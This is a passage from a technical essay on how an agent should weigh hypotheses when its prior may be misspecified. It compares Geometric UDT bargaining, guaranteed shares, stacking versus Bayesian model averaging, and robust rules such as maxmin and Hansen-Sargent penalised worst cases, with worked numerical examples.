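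Demski's example shows how this can go wrong. People value either rainbows or puppies, and the machine's prior gives each possibility 50 percent. The machine will learn which is true soon after it starts running. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the real world counts, the best policy is to make whichever people turn out to value, which has an expected value of 95.

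But values can also extend to what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that, if people value rainbows, they also care just as much about the rainbows the machine would have made had they valued puppies, and the same is true of puppies. Demski calls hypotheses like these "nosy neighbors". The values now look like this:

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected value |
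|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An agent that follows UDT will always make rainbows. It will do so even after it has conclusive evidence that people value puppies.

*Geometric UDT* avoids this by treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. The disagreement point is what an agent that updates in the ordinary way would do. The agent estimates how much each policy would gain over that point under each hypothesis, then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains. It also has to exclude policies that lose under any hypothesis, because two losses multiply to a positive number, as a commenter on the essay pointed out.

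In the example, an agent that updates would make whichever item people value, scoring 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. No policy improves on both scores, since more rainbows always mean fewer puppies, so the machine keeps to the disagreement point. In other cases, a trade can improve both scores. Suppose the machine could make 50 rainbows or 100 puppies if people value rainbows, and 100 rainbows or 50 puppies if they value puppies, with each item worth one point. Updating would yield 50 points under either hypothesis. Making puppies in the first case and rainbows in the second would yield 100 under either.

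The chosen policy is Pareto optimal, so by the complete class theorem it is the best policy for some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, and contrasts it with the "honest" prior, which contains the agent's real probabilities. In the example with the table, the honest prior is 50 percent each, while the fair prior gives 9/19 (about 47 percent) to rainbows and 10/19 (about 53 percent) to puppies. All three policies have the same expected value under the fair prior, so the machine can make whichever people value without violating expected utility theory. It only has to use a prior that differs slightly from its actual beliefs.

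One commenter argued that if people care about both cases equally, the machine should always make rainbows, because they are worth more. Demski agreed that this would be right if the 50 percent figures described people's preferences. If they instead describe uncertainty about people's true values, he wants a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true. He compares this to frequentist statisticians looking for methods that work whatever the true value of a quantity. His policy guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than it would if the agent updated. Another policy may still do better under a particular hypothesis. If people value rainbows, for example, always making them would have been worth 200 instead of 100.

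Demski believes that everything in *Geometric UDT* can be recast as uncertainty about which prior is correct. If values are included as facts in the description of the world, uncertainty about values becomes uncertainty about the right prior. This would make the proposal closely related to the problem of a misspecified prior, although he does not work out the details.

Geometric UDT gives only limited protection in our coin example. The 10 percent hypothesis predicts about 100 heads in the next 1,000 flips, which would soon lead an agent that updates to give that hypothesis nearly all the influence. The disagreement point is therefore very generous when its value is calculated in advance under that hypothesis. But if 400 flips land heads, an agent that updates will take away almost all of the hypothesis's influence, and the bargain permits this. Geometric UDT prevents the agent from dismissing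 a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, but it does not preserve one that has since predicted badly. That would require a disagreement point independent of the record, such as the fixed 10 percent of the research budget.

### Bargaining before and after the evidence

*Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) models the timing of the bargain among experts who want the same outcome but have different prior beliefs about how to achieve it. The treatment could be a medical procedure or a public policy. The paper cites research on capital punishment in which models that differ only in plausible assumptions give estimates ranging from 20 lives saved per execution to 60 lost. Data may not settle such disputes, because the experts disagree about how to interpret them.

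The experts choose a treatment by Nash bargaining, with the existing treatment as the disagreement point. They can bargain before they see the data and agree on a rule that assigns a treatment to each possible result. Or they can wait for the data, update their beliefs separately and then bargain over which treatment to use.

In both cases, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that the outcome is what a single planner would choose if the planner's belief were a weighted average of the experts' beliefs. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to the gain they expect from the chosen treatment. If one expert expects a gain of 6 and another expects a gain of 2, their weights are 25 and 75 percent. The more sceptical expert has more influence because a smaller expected gain is easier to wipe out, which would reduce the product of the expected gains to zero.

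If the experts bargain before seeing the data, the data multiplies the ratio of their weights by the Bayes factor, which is the probability one expert gave to the data divided by the probability the other gave. This is performance weighting again, and it agrees with Critch's theorem about parties who settle on a policy in advance. If they bargain after seeing the data, their weights depend only on the gains they now expect, so an expert who gave the data a very low probability loses no weight for it. Bargaining after the data therefore provides something like a guaranteed share of influence.

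Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that this leads to under-reaction when there are two possible states of the world and the available treatments meet some technical conditions. The group responds less to strong evidence than it would have agreed to in advance. They also prove that the result is inadmissible, because some other rule would do better in both states. They suspect that under-reaction occurs more generally, but their proof relies on the fact that, with two states, evidence can point in only two directions.

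We can see the problem by putting numbers into an example called "hard choices". There are two new procedures, A and B, and two possible states. A is better in one state, and B is better in the other. The right procedure improves on the existing treatment by 10 units, and the wrong one does 20 units of harm. One expert is 90 percent sure that A is right, and the other is 90 percent sure that B is. Both will see the results of three patients, and both believe that each result has an 80 percent chance of pointing to the right procedure.

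Each result that points to A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4. If the experts bargain in advance, they adopt A when the evidence favours it by more than 2 to 1, the ratio of the possible harm to the possible benefit. With three patients, two results for A and one against are enough, since together they favour A by 4 to 1. If the experts bargain afterwards, the one who started at 9 to 1 against A must also agree, so the evidence has to favour A by more than 18 to 1, which happens only if all three results point to A.

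The table gives the average benefit of each rule. The first row uses the reliability the two experts assume, and the other rows show the benefit if both are wrong about it.

| True chance that a result points to the right procedure | Follow the majority | Act only if all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 6.88 | 4.96 |
| 67 percent | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 50 percent | −5 | −1.25 |

When the experts are right about the reliability of the data, following the majority is better whichever procedure is right. Neither expert's prior matters, and giving the sceptic a veto only wastes information. If the experts were completely certain of their views, they would never abandon the existing treatment, however strong the evidence became.

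The cautious rule is better, however, if both experts overestimate the data's reliability and the true reliability is below two thirds. Neither expert considered this possibility, so their priors are misspecified, and the proof that the cautious rule is inadmissible does not cover it. The example therefore supports premise 5 in one kind of case, where every hypothesis shares the same mistake and that mistake makes the group too ready to act.

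However, the cautious rule does better here because the existing treatment is safe. If keeping it were dangerous, the sceptic's veto would do harm by delaying a change. The sceptic's view of the two procedures also contributes little to the benefit, and it may be just as wrong as the other expert's. A group worried about unreliable data could be just as cautious by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, without protecting anyone's influence.

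Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider bargaining in advance ideal but often impractical, because the experts would have to plan for every result they might see and then refuse all requests to renegotiate. Researchers sometimes do this by committing to an analysis plan before they collect data. If an agent's prior is misspecified, even a plan that covers every result it can imagine may leave out the one that occurs.

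### Hypotheses that block each other

Bargaining gives each hypothesis a veto over any option that would leave it worse off than the disagreement point. This is a problem when two hypotheses are exactly opposed. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time under one hypothesis and 40 percent under another, and a bookmaker offers even odds. A bet of 10 dollars on heads has an expected gain of 2 dollars under the first hypothesis and an expected loss of 2 dollars under the second. For a bet on tails, the gain and loss are reversed. If the disagreement point is not to bet, the agent can't make either bet, even if a hundred other hypotheses favour heads.

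Demski acknowledges a worse version of this problem in *Geometric UDT*. If two hypotheses about values are exact negatives of each other, any policy that harms neither gives both a gain of zero, which makes the whole product zero. The agent is then indifferent between the disagreement point and a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis without harming these two. One possible fix is to leave the pair out of the product and require only that neither loses.

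That repair fails when every hypothesis on the list has an exact opposite, because no policy can then help one without harming another. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning methods generate the hypotheses. He suggests the agent might have to bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true one.

The veto causes the deadlock, and an agent can guarantee each hypothesis a share of influence without giving it a veto. If the agent allots 50 dollars to each of the two hypotheses about the coin and bets each allotment separately, the bets cancel out. The agent can still bet on heads with money allotted to a third hypothesis.

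### Copies of the same hypothesis

Near-copies of a hypothesis, which could inflate one idea's weight in a forecasting team, also cause trouble in bargaining. Suppose the research institute gives its two hypotheses equal weight, so each gets half the budget. Someone then splits the minority hypothesis into two versions that differ only in a minor detail, and money spent on one helps the other equally. If all three hypotheses have equal weight, the institute now maximises x(1 − x)², where x is the leading hypothesis's share of the budget. That share falls to a third, even though nobody has learned anything new about the disease. With nine versions of the minority hypothesis, it falls to 10 percent.

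Ngo's proposal has the same weakness. If every discipline or style of reasoning gets some influence, people can change the verdict by inventing new ones. Reducing the influence of those that perform badly is a natural remedy, but it brings back performance weighting.

Bayesian updating does not have this problem. If the agent splits a hypothesis into copies that share its prior weight, the blend's predictions don't change. *Geometric UDT* offers a similar correction, which weights each hypothesis in the product by its probability. In the budget example, the two versions of the minority hypothesis would each have a weight of one quarter, and the leading hypothesis would again get half of the money. Demski claims only that this makes the result depend less on how the agent divides its hypotheses.

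The correction works in the budget example because the weights stay fixed at a total of one half. If the agent took them from the posterior, the minority share would fall back to 1 percent. The correction also does not deal with disagreement points, because each copy still brings its own guaranteed minimum. The agent would have to set one guarantee for each family of similar hypotheses and let the members divide it. It would then need a rule for deciding which hypotheses belong to the same family. Similar past predictions do not reliably show this, because hypotheses that have agreed so far may disagree about what happens next.

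### Deciding which hypotheses qualify

A Bayesian agent can add hypotheses to its list at little risk, but it can guarantee a meaningful share of influence only to a short list of them, because the shares cannot total more than 100 percent. If the minimum is 1 percent, at most 100 hypotheses can have it, and with 100 of them every share would be fixed, so their track records would have no effect. A million hypotheses could be guaranteed at most one millionth each, which would hardly affect any decision.

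The agent still has to choose which hypotheses go on the list. If it admits only those that have predicted well, it uses performance weighting to choose which hypotheses to protect from performance weighting. If it admits those that seemed plausible at the start, it relies on the same judgement that produced the misspecified prior. Demski's winning coalition needs to contain the true hypothesis with very high probability. This may be possible in the problem he discusses, but under premise 1 the truth is probably not on the list at all.

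Ngo's example suggests a more useful test, which is to protect a hypothesis if the same way of thinking has worked well elsewhere. The economics subagent deserves some influence because economists have learned something about subjects other than the one in dispute. The 10 percent hypothesis about our coin would fail unless its method had succeeded with other coins. Success elsewhere is also a track record, though a broader one, so an agent using this test would still choose which hypotheses to protect based on past performance.

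## The case for choosing weights by how well the blend predicts

Statisticians have another answer to misspecification, called stacking, which chooses weights by how well the blend of hypotheses predicts. It uses neither bargaining nor a guaranteed minimum. They argue that performance weighting goes wrong because it scores each hypothesis separately, although the agent will use them together. Under stacking, a hypothesis with a poor record keeps some weight if including it improves the blend's predictions, and otherwise gets none. The agent therefore doesn't need to decide in advance which hypotheses to protect.

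### Scoring the blend

Statisticians use the name Bayesian model averaging for a blend with Bayesian weights. After n observations, it gives hypothesis k a weight proportional to

(prior weight of k) × p_k(y₁) × p_k(y₂) × … × p_k(yₙ),

where p_k(yᵢ) is the probability that hypothesis k gave to observation i. The stacking rule that Yao and colleagues recommend chooses the weights w₁, …, w_K that maximise

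ln[w₁p₁(y₁) + … + w_K p_K(y₁)] + … + ln[w₁p₁(yₙ) + … + w_K p_K(yₙ)].

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Each term is the negative of the blend's log loss on one observation, so the rule minimises the blend's total log loss.

Most statistical models have parameters to estimate, and a flexible model could get a high weight just by fitting the data closely. To prevent this, statisticians fit each model to all the observations except one, record the probability it gives to the one left out, and repeat this for every observation. The two hypotheses about our coin have no parameters to estimate, so we can use their predictions directly.

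Bayesian model averaging multiplies each hypothesis's probabilities over all the observations before comparing the hypotheses. Stacking blends the hypotheses' predictions for each observation, so one hypothesis can make up for another's bad prediction. The table shows how the blend's log loss depends on the weights after 100 flips with 40 heads.

| Weight of the 60 percent hypothesis | Weight of the 10 percent hypothesis | Blend's probability of heads | Total log loss (nats) |
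|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 75.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 67.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 69.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 77.8 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 98.4 |

Suppose we start in the first row and move 1 percent of the weight to the 10 percent hypothesis. The blend's probability of heads falls from 0.600 to 0.595, which adds 0.0084 nats of log loss on each head and saves 0.0124 on each tail. Over 40 heads and 60 tails, the net saving is about 0.41 nats. Each further transfer saves less, because the blend already predicts tails better and heads worse. The savings stop when

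40/(0.1 + 0.5w) = 60/(0.9 − 0.5w), and therefore w = 0.6,

where w is the weight of the 60 percent hypothesis.

With ten times as many flips in the same proportions, every log loss in the table is multiplied by ten, but the best weights are still 60 and 40 percent. Stacking can therefore settle on a mixture, while Bayesian model averaging cannot, because the Bayesian odds between the two hypotheses keep growing.

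Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the Bayesian method "soft model selection". The method assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses produced all the data, and it spreads its weight only while the data leave it unclear which one. In his example, points on a plane belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Under each hypothesis, the class consists of the points inside one particular circle. A majority vote of the three hypotheses is always right, but Bayesian model averaging moves its weight to a single circle, so its accuracy on new points falls as it gets more data.

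The two methods agree when the agent believes that one of its hypotheses is true. Yao (2019) explains in *Bayesian Aggregation* that such an agent would forecast future data with the Bayesian blend, and that the Bayesian weights score best against that forecast. The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on whether the agent trusts its list of hypotheses to include the true one, although the priors inside each model also matter in practice.

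### The simulations behind current practice

Stacking began in machine learning in the 1990s as a way to combine single-number predictions. Yao and colleagues extended it to full probability distributions and tested it in simulations. In the simplest one, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight hypotheses have the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8, so all of them are false.

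Bayesian model averaging converges on the hypothesis with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. No blend matches the truth exactly, but putting 60 percent of the weight on mean 3 and 40 percent on mean 4 reduces the divergence to about 0.011 nats. Yao and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times with samples of 3 to 200 observations, and scored each method on 200 new data points. Stacking had the better log score except in extremely small samples.

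They also added more copies of the hypothesis with mean 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations. If every copy gets the same prior weight as the other hypotheses, Bayesian model averaging shifts towards mean 4 and predicts worse. Stacking is unaffected because copies add no new blends. It therefore avoids the problem that near-copies cause for bargaining and guaranteed shares, without sorting hypotheses into families.

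A second simulation is closer to ordinary statistical work. The outcome depends on 15 variables, but each of the 15 models uses only one of them. Yao and colleagues compared seven methods over 100 runs and found that stacking generally predicted best. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth repeated this design with 200 observations in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2024). Measured by log score, Bayesian model averaging did worse than stacking by 0.11 nats per new observation, and equal weights did worse by only 0.02. The Bayesian weights often concentrated on a single model, which varied from one simulated data set to the next.

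Equal weights did well here because every variable was relevant. On a real dataset from California, Reichelt and colleagues found that stacking beat equal weights by 0.20 nats but beat Bayesian model averaging by only 0.02. They also constructed a case in which stacking has little to offer, because one of the two models is clearly better and the other adds nothing. Stacking and Bayesian model averaging both gave the better model nearly all the weight, and Bayesian model averaging predicted slightly better.

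Yao and colleagues also tried a case in which one of the 15 models was true. With large samples, stacking put nearly all its weight on the true model, but Bayesian model averaging did not. They attribute this to the priors on the parameters inside each model. If a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 hardly changes the model's predictions, but it cuts the model's posterior weight by a factor of about ten. So part of stacking's advantage in these experiments does not depend on the true model being absent from the list.

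One of their real examples shows how a minority model can be useful in a blend. They combined eight models of whether households in Bangladesh would switch from a well contaminated with arsenic to a safe one, using data on 3,020 respondents. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model and 9 percent to the simplest one. Although the flexible model could reproduce anything the simple one predicted, its curve had a doubtful bend at very short distances to the nearest safe well, and including the simple model flattened that bend slightly.

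### A test with programs written by a language model

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies stacking to hypotheses generated by a language model. It builds on Large Language Bayes, a method in which a language model reads a description of a problem and writes many probabilistic programs, each of which defines a statistical model. The original method combines the programs by Bayesian model averaging. Nobody has reason to expect that one of the programs describes the true process, so the problem is M-open.

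The three tasks were to predict the expected annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfires. For each task, a language model wrote 250 candidate programs, and the researchers discarded duplicates and programs that did not run. They fitted the remaining programs to 20 counties and tested the blends on 10 others. The table shows the log score on the held-out counties, and a higher score is better.

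| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Bayesian score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Bayesian model averaging chose a single program in every task, even though it had only 20 data points. Stacking divided the weight between two or three programs. It gave the program that Bayesian model averaging chose almost no weight in the hurricane task and a third of the weight in the wildfire task. Yet the two methods were nearly equally accurate. Bayesian model averaging was more accurate by 0.016 on hurricanes, stacking was more accurate by 0.025 on wildfires, and they tied on flooding.

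With only 10 test counties per task and no error bars, we can't tell from these differences which method predicts better. The experiment does show that Bayesian weighting can put nearly all the weight on one program after very little data, even though quite different weights predict about equally well. A weight of 1.000 was therefore poor evidence that the other programs were useless.

It is less clear that the spread of weights reflects real diversity. The flooding scores tied exactly even though 41 percent of the weight had moved to another program, which suggests that the two programs made almost identical predictions for the test counties. The researchers removed programs with identical code, but programs with different code can still make the same predictions. The flooding score of −370 is also very low, even spread over ten counties. The blend gave the actual losses a tiny probability,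 so better programs would have helped far more than better weights.

Two technical choices also limit what we can conclude. Bhide and colleagues penalised stacking weights far from the Bayesian ones, so pure stacking might have given different weights. They also approximated the leave-one-out scores because the exact values were too hard to compute. They acknowledge that the experiments do not establish that the stacking weights measure the true uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the result depends on the quality and variety of the programs.

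### Adding every blend to the list

Minka suggests a way to get the benefits of blending while remaining Bayesian. The agent treats each possible set of weights as a hypothesis and updates the probabilities of these hypotheses. For our coin, this replaces the two original hypotheses with every probability of heads from 10 to 60 percent. That range includes the true value of 40 percent, so Bayesian updating will converge to it.

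In this example, an agent that spreads its prior evenly over the possible weights has a total log loss of 68.7 nats after 100 flips with 40 heads. That is a large improvement, 7.4 nats better than with only the two original hypotheses. It is also within 1.4 nats of the best fixed blend, although the agent did not know the best weights in advance.

Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on 50 classification data sets in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. They generated many combinations of models and used Bayesian methods to weight the combinations. Their method classified 83.9 percent of cases correctly on average, compared with 81.6 percent for ordinary Bayesian model averaging and 82.4 percent for a single decision tree. Three of the 50 data sets account for about half of the gap between the two Bayesian methods, so the typical gain was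 smaller than the average gain. Boosting, an older method without a Bayesian justification, reached 83.6 percent.

Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, gives three replies to the proposal to enlarge the list. The first is that a larger list slows learning. An agent with two hypotheses only has to find out which is better, while an agent with every blend of the two has to estimate a weight. Massari proves that if one of the original hypotheses is true, a Bayesian who uses every blend will eventually lose all their wealth to a trader who uses the original list and moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior at each update.

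This loss is real but may be small. Suppose the coin does land heads 60 percent of the time. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the agent with every blend has lost about 1.4 nats more than the agent with two hypotheses, and after a million flips in the same proportion the gap is about 6 nats. The gap grows very slowly but without limit, which is why the first agent is eventually ruined. If the true chance of heads is 40 percent, the agent with two hypotheses loses about 8 nats for every 100 flips. The reply is stronger when there are many hypotheses, since the agent then has many weights to learn.

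Massari's second reply is that some models cannot be blended into a new model of the same kind. His example is a regression and a forest of decision trees, which have no common parameter that could be set halfway between them. But if both give probabilities for the same events, the agent can average those probabilities and treat the weights as the unknown parameter. His objection is stronger against anyone who wants a single model that explains the data, because an average of two predictions may not correspond to any intelligible account of the process.

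The third reply is that a committed Bayesian would never enlarge the list of hypotheses, because they are certain the truth is already on it. This is correct, but it applies equally to stacking, slow updating and guaranteed shares. Anyone considering these remedies has already stopped treating the prior as a complete statement of their beliefs. The reply explains why an agent might fail to repair its prior, but it is no reason for a statistician who knows the list is incomplete to leave it alone.

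Computing time can be a more practical obstacle. Yao and colleagues compared stacking with a mixture model, which estimates the models and their weights together. In samples of 4 to 50 observations, the mixture model took about 30 times as long and predicted worse. They still prefer to build one larger model that includes the separate ones as special cases, where possible. *To select or not to select* (Riha et al., 2026) gives some support for this in a simple example where the larger model has the correct structure. That model could overfit when the true effect was small, but it had the best expected performance over the range of effects considered.

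*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) builds the blending into the posterior. It defines a posterior that rewards predictive ability, and proves that it converges to the average of models that predicts best. If one of the models is the true process, the weight concentrates on it, as under ordinary Bayesian updating. If none is true and averaging them improves the predictions, the weight stays spread out however much data arrives. An agent using such a method would not have to decide beforehand whether its list contains the truth.

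### When stacking leaves a minority with nothing

Stacking does not guarantee any hypothesis a share of the weight. If our coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, stacking gives the 10 percent hypothesis a weight of exactly zero. In an analysis of US Senate elections, Yao and colleagues found that stacking gave almost no weight to any model containing one of two competing measures of voters' preferences.

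A hypothesis whose weight has fallen to zero can recover, however, because stacking recalculates the weights from all the data. Suppose 70 of the first 100 flips are heads, but only 30 of the next 100 are. Half of all flips are now heads, and stacking gives the 10 percent hypothesis a weight of 20 percent, while the Bayesian odds against it are still more than 10^42 to one. A hypothesis can regain weight much more easily under stacking, but only once including it would have improved the blend's predictions over the whole record.

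With little data, stacking can also eliminate a useful hypothesis by accident. If the true chance of heads is 40 percent, the best long-run weights for the two hypotheses are 60 and 40 percent. But after five flips, stacking has about a 40 percent chance of putting all the weight on one of them. Yao and colleagues found leave-one-out scores unreliable when a model had fewer than five observations per parameter.

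One remedy is to penalise unequal weights. Reichelt and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps every weight above zero but has less effect as data accumulate, so it works like a guaranteed share that shrinks. In their experiments, no penalty strength improved predictions over plain stacking, and strong penalties generally made them worse. They still think some protection could be sensible in other applications, since weights chosen from limited data can overfit.

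Stacking may also undervalue a hypothesis that predicts well only in certain conditions. Hierarchical stacking, which Yao describes, lets the weights vary with the conditions of each prediction, so a model with little weight overall can get a large weight where it predicts well. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) uses this method to combine three models of stars, with weights that change smoothly with a star's measured properties. Hierarchical stacking has many more weights to estimate, so it partly pools information between similar cases to keep the estimates stable.

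None of these versions can score a hypothesis on conditions that are absent from the data. The theoretical results for stacking concern its average performance on new data from the same process as the old, whereas the Bayesian bound holds for every possible sequence. Suppose two models of a river agree about every flood on record but disagree about what a much larger flood would do to a dam. Every split of the weight between them gets the same score, so stacking gives no reason to prefer one split over another, even though the right height for the dam may depend on the split.

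## The case for hedging in the choice of action instead of in the weights

The engineer with two river models can build the dam before settling their weights. If a slightly taller dam would hold under both models, the engineer can build that one and revise the weights when a large flood comes. Some economists, borrowing from control theory, recommend this approach in general. Beliefs should follow the evidence, and the agent should be cautious only when choosing an action.

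If this works, it defeats premise 4 of the argument for guaranteed shares, that nothing corrects the errors of the leading hypothesis. A cautious choice rule also leaves the agent's forecasts unchanged and has an effect only when the agent has something to gain or lose, whereas a guaranteed share changes every forecast on which the hypotheses differ, even when nothing is at stake.

### Maxmin and minimax regret

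Suppose an agent assigns posterior probabilities of 0.97 to hypothesis H1 and 0.03 to H2. Act A has utility 10 under H1 and −100 under H2, while act B has utility 6 under both. The expected utility of A is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks A.

Maxmin expected utility judges each act by its lowest expected utility under any probability distribution in a given set. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proved that an agent's preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. One of these, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either. For example, one act might pay 10 under H1 and nothing under H2, and another the reverse. A fair toss between them has an expected payoff of 5 whichever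 hypothesis is true. A maxmin agent can strictly prefer the toss to both acts, but an agent that maximises expected utility cannot.

If the set includes both H1 and H2, maxmin values A at −100 and B at 6, so it picks B.

An agent using minimax regret instead measures how far each act falls short of the best act under each hypothesis. This shortfall, or regret, is 106 if the agent picks A and H2 is true, but only 4 if it picks B and H1 is true. The agent then picks the act whose largest regret is smallest, which is again B.

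Guaranteeing H2 a 10 percent share also leads to choosing B, because A is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. But the rules lead to different choices if A loses only 10 under H2.

| Rule | A loses 100 under H2 | A loses 10 under H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A (6.7 against 6) | A (9.4 against 6) |
| 10 percent share for H2 | B (−1 against 6) | A (8 against 6) |
| Maxmin | B (−100 against 6) | B (−10 against 6) |
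| Minimax regret | B (regret of 106 against 4) | B (regret of 16 against 4) |

With the guaranteed share, the agent accepts A if the possible loss is below 30. With maxmin, the agent rejects A unless A yields more than 6 under H2 as well, in which case A is better under both hypotheses and the agent needs no special rule. The threshold is only slightly lower with minimax regret, where the agent accepts A if A yields more than 2 under H2.

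Neither worst-case rule uses the posterior, so both would still pick B if H2 had a probability of one in a billion. As with Nash bargaining over actions, a single absurd hypothesis can block an act that is better under every other hypothesis. An agent that uses a worst-case rule must therefore choose which hypotheses to include at least as carefully as one that guarantees each hypothesis a share.

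Minimax regret does take account of what the agent might miss. If A paid 30 under H1 and lost 10 under H2, the agent could miss out on 24 by picking B but only 16 by picking A. It would then choose A under minimax regret, but still choose B under maxmin. However, an option that the agent doesn't take can also change its choice under minimax regret. Suppose A again pays 10 under H1 and loses 10 under H2, and the agent discovers a third act that pays 25 under H1 and loses 50 under H2. The largest regret is now 16 for A, 19 for B and 56 for the new act. The agent switches from B to A, although the payoffs of both are the same as before.

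The theorem allows a smaller set of distributions, which makes maxmin less extreme. For example, an agent could consider only distributions that give H2 a weight between 3 and 10 percent. It would make the same choices in both columns of the table as an agent that guarantees H2 a 10 percent share.

A guaranteed share and maxmin still differ when H2 is the more optimistic hypothesis. Suppose a long shot pays 1 under H1 and 100 under H2, and the alternative is B. With a guaranteed 10 percent share for H2, the long shot is worth 10.9, so the agent takes it. Maxmin uses the least favourable weight for H2, 3 percent, which makes the long shot worth 3.97, so the agent chooses B. A guaranteed share is therefore not always cautious, because it makes the agent gamble on the rewards that H2 predicts as well as avoid the dangers.

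### The penalised worst case

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe a rule between expected utility and the pure worst case. The agent starts with a reference distribution q, but considers every other distribution p as well. It values an act at

V = the minimum over p of [expected utility under p + θ × D(p‖q)],

where D is KL divergence and θ is a positive constant. The second term is a penalty that makes distributions count for less the further they are from the reference. When θ is very large, only distributions close to q matter, and the rule approaches expected utility. When θ is close to zero, the penalty almost disappears and the rule approaches the pure worst case.

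The minimum has a simple formula. For two hypotheses with reference probabilities q₁ and q₂ and utilities u₁ and u₂, it is

V = −θ ln(q₁ e^(−u₁/θ) + q₂ e^(−u₂/θ)).

To find the distribution that produces this minimum, we multiply each reference probability by e^(−u/θ) and rescale. This moves weight towards whichever hypothesis gives the act the lower payoff. The table applies the formula to act A, with the posterior as the reference. Act B is worth 6 throughout.

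| Constant θ | Value of A if it loses 100 | Worst-case weight of H2 | Value of A if it loses 10 | Worst-case weight of H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3% | 9.4 | 3.1% |
| 50 | −0.8 | 22% | 9.3 | 4.4% |
| 5 | −82.5 | nearly 100% | 5.2 | 63% |

With a constant of 50, the agent rejects A when the possible loss is 100 and accepts A when the possible loss is 10, just as it would with a 10 percent share for H2. But the weight of H2 now depends on the stakes, and is 22 percent for the large loss and 4.4 percent for the small one. For the long shot that yields 100 under H2, the weight falls to 0.4 percent, so the agent does not gamble on H2.

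Hansen and Sargent stress that these worst-case weights are not beliefs, since they depend on the agent's utility function and the decision it faces. The agent still forecasts using a 3 percent probability for H2, and uses 22 percent only to judge whether A is worth the risk. Hansen and Sargent also show that, under a range of conditions, the policy this rule selects is the best policy for some prior. Such a policy is usually admissible, which answers the objection that departing from Bayes' rule may leave the agent worse off under every hypothesis.

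### Dangers that no listed hypothesis describes

So far, these rules have only moved weight between H1 and H2. Neither they nor guaranteed shares offer protection when an act is acceptable under both hypotheses but dangerous for a reason neither describes.

Our two hypotheses about the coin, for example, give heads a probability of 60 and 10 percent. Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 5 on heads. The expected gain is 1 under the 60 percent hypothesis and 8.5 under the other, so it is positive under every blend of the two. An agent using maxmin over the list would accept the bet, and guaranteeing either hypothesis a share of the weight could not change the decision. If the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, the agent loses an average of 2 per flip.

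Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call an agent that applies maxmin to its list "misspecification neutral". Such an agent is cautious about which model is right, but acts as if one of them must be. Their own criterion takes the worst case over all distributions, with a penalty that depends on the distance to the nearest listed model:

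V = the minimum over p of [expected utility under p + θ × the smallest D(p‖q) for any listed q].

The unlisted distributions need no theory behind them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say they form a "protective belt" around the listed models. A related method replaces the penalty with a limit and takes the worst case over every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects methods of this kind to maxmin expected utility.

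With a constant of 20, the worst case for the coin bet is a 76 percent chance of heads, which is outside the 10 to 60 percent range that blends can reach. The bet would lose 1.41 per flip at that probability. The penalty adds back 1.15, for a value of about −0.26, so the agent declines.

Here the penalty applies to the probabilities of heads and tails, so the worst case can fall outside the listed hypotheses. In the example with H1 and H2, it applied to the weights of the hypotheses, so the worst case could only be another blend of the two. Hansen and Sargent treat doubt about the prior over the models and doubt about the models themselves as separate concerns, since an agent may have either or both.

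The penalised worst case helps when the agent has misjudged the probability of an outcome, but not when it has left the outcome out. If every listed hypothesis gives an event zero probability, any distribution that allows the event has an infinite KL divergence from all of them, and therefore an infinite penalty. For example, if neither hypothesis about the coin allows for a bookmaker who refuses to pay, the agent will ignore that danger whatever the constant.

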